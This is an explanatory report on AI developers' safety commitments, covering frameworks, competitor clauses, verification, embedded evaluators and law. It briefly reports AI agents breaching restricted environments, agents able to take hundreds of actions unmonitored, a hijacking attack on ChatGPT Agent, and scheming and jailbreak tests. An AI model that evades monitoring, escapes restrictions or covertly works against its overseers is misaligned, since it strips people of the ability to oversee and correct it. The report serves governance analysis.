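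OpenAI's framework requires a model rated High to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but it does not say how much risk may remain. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Two honest testers could read the same results and disagree about whether OpenAI may release the model. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and can do so without consulting the safety group, whose members it appoints for one-year terms.

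Anthropic's policy is stronger on who makes decisions than on what the company must do. It describes its safety goals as "not hard commitments" and lists its most demanding standards separately, as recommendations for the whole industry. Its procedures are more detailed than OpenAI's. At least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, staff can report breaches anonymously, and an outside firm reviews compliance about once a year. That review covers only procedure, such as whether reports were published on time, and does not assess whether the models are safe.

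OpenAI's Critical threshold had its first real use on 1 September 2026, when the company's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached it in cybersecurity. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* points out that the tougher safeguards had until then been theoretical. In response, OpenAI made Astra harder to use for attacks and began monitoring it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said these measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work".

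The framework was less ready than the safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was under way. The September announcement still linked to the 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was working on a framework for its new training safeguards. OpenAI did not break a promise, because it had only said that it expected to make the update. But it seems to have still been revising its rules when the first model for which they were most needed arrived.

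### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google tests for warning signs that a model is approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached one, the company applies security measures and has its own governance bodies judge a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

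Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 contains the most drastic response. Meta would not release a model it rated high risk, and would stop developing one it rated critical risk. The threshold for critical risk is correspondingly high, because a model meets it only if it would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe that Meta could not prevent by other means.

The framework that xAI issued in August 2025 sets numerical limits. A model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about biological and chemical weapons, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Anyone with access to the model can check such limits, which is an advantage over a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But the MASK limit is lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass.

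### Clauses that depend on rivals

A *competitor clause* lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them. OpenAI's clause applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", provided that it:

- has rigorously confirmed what the other company did;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
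- publicly acknowledges the change; and
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and shares information to prove it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Readers of the short version, in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, could easily have misjudged the clause, because that post says safeguards would stay "at a level more protective" without saying than what. The full text compares them with the careless rival's safeguards, which could be very weak.

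Under the framework, OpenAI's safety group also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards, when it judges whether an ordinary release is safe enough. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard for an OpenAI release without the public notice that the competitor clause requires.

Google's framework of February 2025 described some of its protections as recommendations to the whole industry, and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework has a similar effect, though it doesn't refer to competitors' safeguards, because Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables a catastrophe if a rival has already released a model that enables the same one.

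### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety commitments used to be stronger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

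Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise on 24 February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, calls the change the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest.

Anthropic's more specific reason, given in the policy itself, is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any rival had forced the choice, because it thought keeping it would probably become harmful.

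People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic plainly presented the old policy as unconditional and could have written a conditional one if it had meant to. From October 2024, the old policy did include a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Few readers would have formed their view of the policy from that footnote, and the rewrite made its exception the normal case.

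Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, and will instead release a model when it concludes from its own arguments that the benefits exceed the risks. He still thinks it is better to drop a commitment openly than to break it quietly later. That is fair, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its reasons. But if a company withdraws a promise when competition makes it hard to keep, even openly, outsiders have a reason to expect it to do the same with its next promise.

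Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its rivals:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does |
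| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that probably include automated AI research. The two promises to delay do not apply to any other model.

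The two promises also don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor's safeguards are weak or unknown, which is the situation most like the present one. Anthropic has no clear lead over OpenAI, so the first promise would not apply. The second applies only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would provide it is only 41%.

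The policy therefore leaves Anthropic free to continue in a close race. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may also pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, and the policy says the company would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. None of these three promises obviously required the pretraining delay that Amodei announced in November. Anthropic did more than it had promised, but a rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely on it to do so again.

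### What competitor clauses get right and wrong

A competitor clause makes the most sense for deliberate misuse. Suppose one developer's model has a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and a rival's equally capable model has none. A terrorist will use the rival's model, so keeping the filter protects almost nobody. The filter also blocks some harmless requests from scientists, and the developer may lose them as customers.

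Accidents are different, because any developer's model can cause one. Suppose that each of three developers has a 1% chance a year of losing control of a model with its safeguards in place, and a 5% chance without them. If all three keep their safeguards, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 3%. If one drops them, the chance rises to about 7%. The other two developers' safeguards are still as useful as before, and if they respond by dropping them too, the chance rises to about 14%.

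OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent the last step, if the company applies it honestly. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that falls behind loses influence over what happens next, not that its safeguards would become useless. This argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one, and it depends on the developer using its position at the frontier to make other companies safer. Gan's racing model gives some reason to doubt it, since in that model, a developer that holds back alone still lowers the overall risk, although by much less than a common rule would.

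The clauses also differ in how easily a mistake could spread. If OpenAI wrongly believed that Meta had dropped a safeguard, it would have to announce its response, and Meta could correct the mistake. People outside the company might not notice a mistake in an ordinary release decision. Anthropic addresses this partly through its approval rules. If comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must describe how they affected the decision, and both the board and the trust must approve the report. The executives who feel competitive pressure most directly therefore cannot use it to justify a decision without that approval.

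### When keeping a promise pays

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a race keeps profit-seeking firms to their promises. A simpler formula shows how strong such a threat has to be. Suppose developers promise each other to test every model for a month. One of them can gain *G* by secretly skipping a test. Its rivals discover this with probability *p*, and from then on they skip their tests too, which costs the cheat *L* in every later period. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the company gives to the next period compared with the present one. The later losses add up to

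L(d + d² + d³ + …) = L × d/(1 − d),

so the company keeps its promise if

G ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d).

For example, a company might gain 10 by breaking its promise and, if rivals detect it, lose 2 in every later period, with each period given 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If rivals always detect cheating, the expected loss is 18 and the company keeps its promise. If they detect it half the time, the expected loss is 9 and the company cheats. The chance of detection has to be at least 56% for the company to keep its promise.

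With a weight of 0.8, the later losses are worth only 8. The company cheats even though it is certain to be caught.

Expecting a race to end soon lowers *d*, because *d* includes the chance that there will be a next period in which the company can be punished. Suppose a period is three months and a company values money three months from now at 98% of money today. If the race has a 92% chance of lasting another three months, *d* is about 0.90. If that chance falls to 80%, with no change in the company's character or the rules, *d* is about 0.78, and the later losses fall from about 18 to about 7. A developer that expects AI to automate its own research within a year or two, and expects the first company to get there to win permanently, has little reason to fear what rivals will do afterwards.

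If everyone knows which period will be the last, the promise can fail from the beginning. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so everyone cheats then. Cheating in the second-to-last period therefore brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Uncertainty about when the last period will come helps to prevent this.

With a competitor clause, a developer tells rivals that their lapses will have consequences. Those consequences can supply the loss *L* that, in the formula, keeps rivals careful, but the loss must fall on the company that lapsed. A developer already far behind may not mind if the leaders become careless too, and may even welcome it if the leaders then have accidents that set them back. Customers, courts and regulators can impose the loss instead, if they find out about the lapse.

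### Studies of the 2023 and 2024 pledges

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release and protect model weights. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani (2025) scored 16 companies on eight such promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They counted only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

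A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since a security team has good reasons to keep its methods secret. These scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. They are still a problem for anyone relying on the pledge, because a promise that nobody can check has a low *p*.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. This second promise made no exception for when rivals are careless. OpenAI's competitor clause and Anthropic's new policy are therefore hard to reconcile with it, unless the freedom to set thresholds includes the freedom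 to raise them in that case.

xAI met the deadline with only a draft, which said that a final version would follow within three months. The final version took six. Stelling and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, later graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 52%. This study judged the quality of the texts, not whether the companies followed them, so a company could score badly and still keep every promise it had made.

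The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that tries to grade both companies' safety commitments and how well they keep them. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. xAI answered a Reuters request for comment with what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Google DeepMind responded to the index that it would keep improving safety as its models became more capable.

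The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and experts chosen by an opponent of regulation might have given higher grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because the same people applied the same standard to every company. The ranking predates Anthropic's rewrite and the pauses of 2026.

### Promises kept late, in part or not at all

The index and the two studies cover many companies shallowly. Individual promises show more clearly how commitments fail.

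In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over the next four years. Press reports the following year, based on unnamed sources, said that the team doing this research never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had turned down its requests for more. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. The specific share made the promise sound firm, but OpenAI never published the figures that would have let anyone check it.

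In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge because its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. The facts partly supported both sides, since Google had tested the model and published the report, but late.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and, according to the change log, dropped the required margin as too precise for the science of the day. These corrections may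 have been sensible, but they also show how a company can return to compliance by changing the rule.

Anthropic made a more awkward change in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access, from the list of attackers its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic says that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users misusing a model, and that few employees would be able to steal one. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it several months before the release.

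OpenAI has partly kept Altman's September 2026 promise to match Anthropic's offer to admit embedded evaluators. On 16 November, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but says that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models and data. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Unless the pilot leads to broader access, OpenAI will have replaced a strong promise with a weaker one.

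Both leading developers have also done things their frameworks did not clearly demand. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, and the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By late 2026, the written commitments were a poor guide to conduct, since developers sometimes did less than they had committed to and sometimes more.

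### Trusts, founders and foundations

A promise is more credible if the person who would gain by breaking it cannot do so alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted unusual corporate structures, partly for this reason.

At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the safety policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Since April 2026, the trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval when choosing the reviewers.

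The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it can still be weaker than it looks. Anthropic will issue the employees a special class of shares that vote only on limited matters and pay nothing. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who are good at choosing directors may not be able to tell whether a model is safe.

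The founders' voting majority protects the company against shareholders who want faster releases, but it does not restrain the founders themselves. A board under their influence approved the end of the promise to pause, and no outside shareholder had to ask for it.

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns only about a quarter of OpenAI but appoints its directors, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A state official can enforce that agreement, so it has more force than any safety framework.

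Two things weaken the foundation's oversight of OpenAI. First, when the structure began, nearly all of the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. Second, a board may have the legal right to stop a release but be unable to do so if employees and investors refuse to accept the decision. In 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that does not test the board's power, because nothing suggests that the executives disagreed.

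### The White House Accord and the laws

The White House Accord of September 2026 commits its six signatories, the five American frontier developers and the chipmaker Nvidia, to four layers of controls and audits. It sets no penalties and, as Gan stresses, no limit on speed. In the promise-keeping formula, the audits can raise *p*, the chance of detection, but *L*, the loss from being caught, is still only the harm from embarrassment. The Accord may still matter as a public standard. OpenAI cited it when letting in outside assessors, and a company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could be sued for deceiving customers or investors.

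California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. The fine alone would not deter a frontier developer, so the law's main effect is to make breaches easier to discover.

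In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not applying the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. Under the law, an official can now demand an answer in a dispute that would previously have been about the company's good faith.

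Companies can limit their legal exposure by separating what the law requires from what they promise voluntarily. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the laws of California and the European Union. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law, as a separate document. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. This separation makes sense because a company that could be fined for missing ambitious goals would set fewer of them. But it also means that courts may not be able to enforce the promises people quote most often.

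SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days. A company can therefore avoid a penalty for breaking its own rules by changing them first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. It sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed legislation to make published frameworks enforceable.

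The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, which includes writing and following a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion.

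A fine that large can make up for a short race, because a company pays it soon after it is caught instead of losing business over many years. If breaking a promise also brings an immediate fine *F*, a company keeps the promise as long as

G ≤ p × (F + L × d/(1 − d)).

In the earlier example with a weight of 0.8, the company cheated even when detection was certain. With a fine of 12, it would keep its promise even if the authorities caught only half of all violations.

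## How a rival's commitment can be checked

Fines and retaliation can hold a developer to its promise only if someone finds out when the developer breaks it. Some promises are much easier to check than others. A promise to stop training would slow the race most directly, but it is the hardest to check.

### What a rival would need to see

The table lists four common promises, starting with the easiest for outsiders to check.

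| Promise | What a rival would need to see | What outsiders can see unaided |
|---|---|---|
| To withhold a model | Proof that the model exists, and who can use it inside and outside the company | Whether it is on sale |
| To run a test | Dated results, including bad ones, and the version of the model tested | Whatever the developer or tester publishes |
| To spend money or computing power on safety | Payroll and computing records, and a fixed definition of safety work | Totals the company announces |
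| To pause training | Records of every large computing job in every data centre for the whole period | Almost nothing |

After endorsing Amodei's essay, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This kind of restraint has a practical advantage, because everyone can see that a developer has broken a promise to withhold a model once the model goes on sale. But a rival can't see whether the developer is using the withheld model to build the next one, or whether the model was ever ready to sell.

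Once a model is on sale, anyone can repeat a published test and see whether the results match. Repeating the test does not show when the developer first ran it, or whether the developer left out other tests that went badly.

Spending on safety leaves records that an auditor can check later, but the total depends on which work counts as safety. A developer that used 5% of its research computing power to look for signs of deception in its models, and another 10% to make them follow instructions, could report a safety share of 5% or 15% without falsifying anything.

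To confirm a pause, a rival needs proof that the developer is not doing forbidden training anywhere. Finding one forbidden training run is enough to show that the developer broke its promise, but finding nothing in nine of the developer's ten data centres does not show that it kept the promise, because a run could be under way in the tenth.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one giving people recipes. It compares the problem with nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed them underground. Amodei has suggested the SALT agreements as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself, but those agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count.

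This may be slightly too pessimistic about pretraining, in which tens of thousands of chips work in step. Their power use rises and falls together, so an electricity supplier or the owner of a rented data centre might notice the training. Reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI paused in August, is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

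Even an observer who could recognise training might misjudge a pause. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller research projects while it postpones pretraining its next model, and these will make up for some of the delay. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in capability research is even harder to check. The chips keep running during the wait, so only somebody who could see what each researcher was doing with the model would know whether Anthropic had kept the promise.

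### Six ways of checking

| Method | What it reveals | Who sees it | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's account of its own tests | Everyone | Few, since the developer chooses the contents |
| Third-party test | How one version of a model behaves | The tester, and the public if the contract allows | Few, apart from early access to the model |
| Audit | Whether records match a rule or a claim | The auditor; others usually get a summary | Many, but only the auditor sees them |
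| Whistleblower | Breaches the company has kept quiet | A regulator, or the public | Potentially any |
| Report on computing power | How much went to each kind of work | A regulator, or the public | The size and timing of training runs |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily work, including training | The evaluator; others get a report | Most, apart from agreed exclusions |

System cards are public, but developers can leave out whatever they prefer not to mention. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei admitting that although Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

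Outside testers can find faults that a developer has missed. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testers at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites.

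Third-party tests often come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss the company's own practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses the model. Apollo sells evaluations and monitoring, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the dates of the break-in support it.

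An audit can cover those practices. Miles Brundage, one of Askell's co-authors, launched an auditing institute called AVERI in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI's founding paper defines four levels of assurance, from short reviews to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper also argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to information that companies do not publish.

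Auditors usually check only a sample, so they are more likely to catch a developer that has broken its commitment repeatedly than one that has done so once. If a developer has skipped one of 20 promised tests and the auditor checks five at random, the chance of finding the gap is 25%. If it has skipped four, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 72%.

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supporting a similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act, says independent checks would also help insurers, who now have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risks.

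An employee can reveal something that no auditor thought to ask about. SB 53 protects certain staff when they take concerns to public officials or to responsible people inside the company, but it may not protect an engineer who talks to a private evaluator.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whether or not his account is right, staff who believe it will be less willing to help an evaluator.

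Government investigators can force a company to hand over records, which a rival cannot do outside a lawsuit. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he can prove that number, there were far more incidents than the handful that made headlines.

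Reports on computing power could show whether a developer had kept a promise to reserve a minimum share of it for safety. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz likes the idea of such a minimum but sees obvious problems in defining it. Publishing exact figures would also help rivals guess when the developer's next model was coming. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the figures privately and publishing only whether the developer had met the minimum. Suppliers could confirm part of the total. Google and SpaceX, for example, know how much capacity Anthropic rents from them, though not necessarily how Anthropic uses it.

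Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If outside tests, an audit and staff each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a broken promise, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one of them would expose it. That chance would be lower if all three relied on the same logs and the company had left something out of them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published the results on 27 August. OpenAI, which called the exercise the first of its kind, tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests could run.

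Neither company's models did best at everything. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*, the Claude models were good at putting higher-priority instructions first and keeping hidden instructions secret. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model break its rules. When asked for facts, Claude often declined to answer, while OpenAI's models answered more questions but made up more of the answers, especially without web access. o3 also did well in tests for *scheming*, in which a model covertly works against the people in charge of it.

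OpenAI's report is more credible than a competitor's usual comparison, because some of its results made OpenAI's own models look worse. Each company also knew that the other was testing its models, which gave both a reason to be fair, and perhaps also to be gentle.

The exchange covered only models that customers could already use. It could not show whether either company had skipped a test before release or was training a more dangerous model. OpenAI said the tests were deliberately difficult and that it did not intend the results as a ranking. Each company had also written its tests with its own models in mind, and may have trained those models to avoid the failures the tests measure.

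Such an exchange also needs the rival's permission. Wired reported early that August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would still allow access for safety tests. OpenAI described the exercise as a pilot, and it is unclear whether the two companies repeated it. The plans they announced in autumn 2026 rely on outside organisations instead.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

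On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that examiners work inside a large bank to notice dangerous risk-taking early, because the bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for the state, and regulators can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas an embedded evaluator is there at the company's invitation.

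Even supervisors with legal power may fail to get problems fixed in time. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that Fed supervisors had noticed weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI evaluators could still be more useful to a rival than US bank examiners in one respect, because the examiners' detailed findings are confidential.

METR's six employees started work at Anthropic in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, but that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo followed in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it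 won't be enough* (2026) describes the agreement's limits on talking to staff.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Free with pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others who approach it |
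| Control over publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrowly defined categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Disputed redactions | METR can challenge them publicly without revealing the contents | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic withholds model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. METR's team is separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

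Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

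Apollo Research will examine specific claims, such as the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommended this approach and warned that the evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. A precise claim is useful to a rival because an evaluator can show when it is false.

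OpenAI's other assessors have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Access of this kind has already exposed a serious weakness. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

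OpenAI received a 61-page report on that pilot, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. A competitor reading the summary would have learned that the monitoring had flaws, but not enough to compare it with the competitor's own monitoring.

METR's assessment at OpenAI could not verify a pause, because an examiner who sees one training run cannot rule out another. METR might have enough access at Anthropic to verify one. It would need a complete list of the company's computing clusters and large jobs, which it could compare with suppliers' bills. It could then state publicly, in a single sentence, that Anthropic had not begun pretraining by a certain date, without revealing how the model works.

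Six people may be too few to do that on top of their other work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, though he still considers the arrangement a real step forward.

Anthropic has also begun working with two other evaluators on more limited terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is due to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

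UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, which covers independent evaluation. The accord's promise to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator would allow much narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. It is unclear how far any of the three companies had carried out that promise by early December.

### What antitrust law allows

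Even if developers could verify one another's pauses, an agreement to pause together might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing or a plain agreement to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which works in three steps:

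1. The challenger shows that the agreement harms competition.
2. The companies show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The challenger can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the benefit with less harm.

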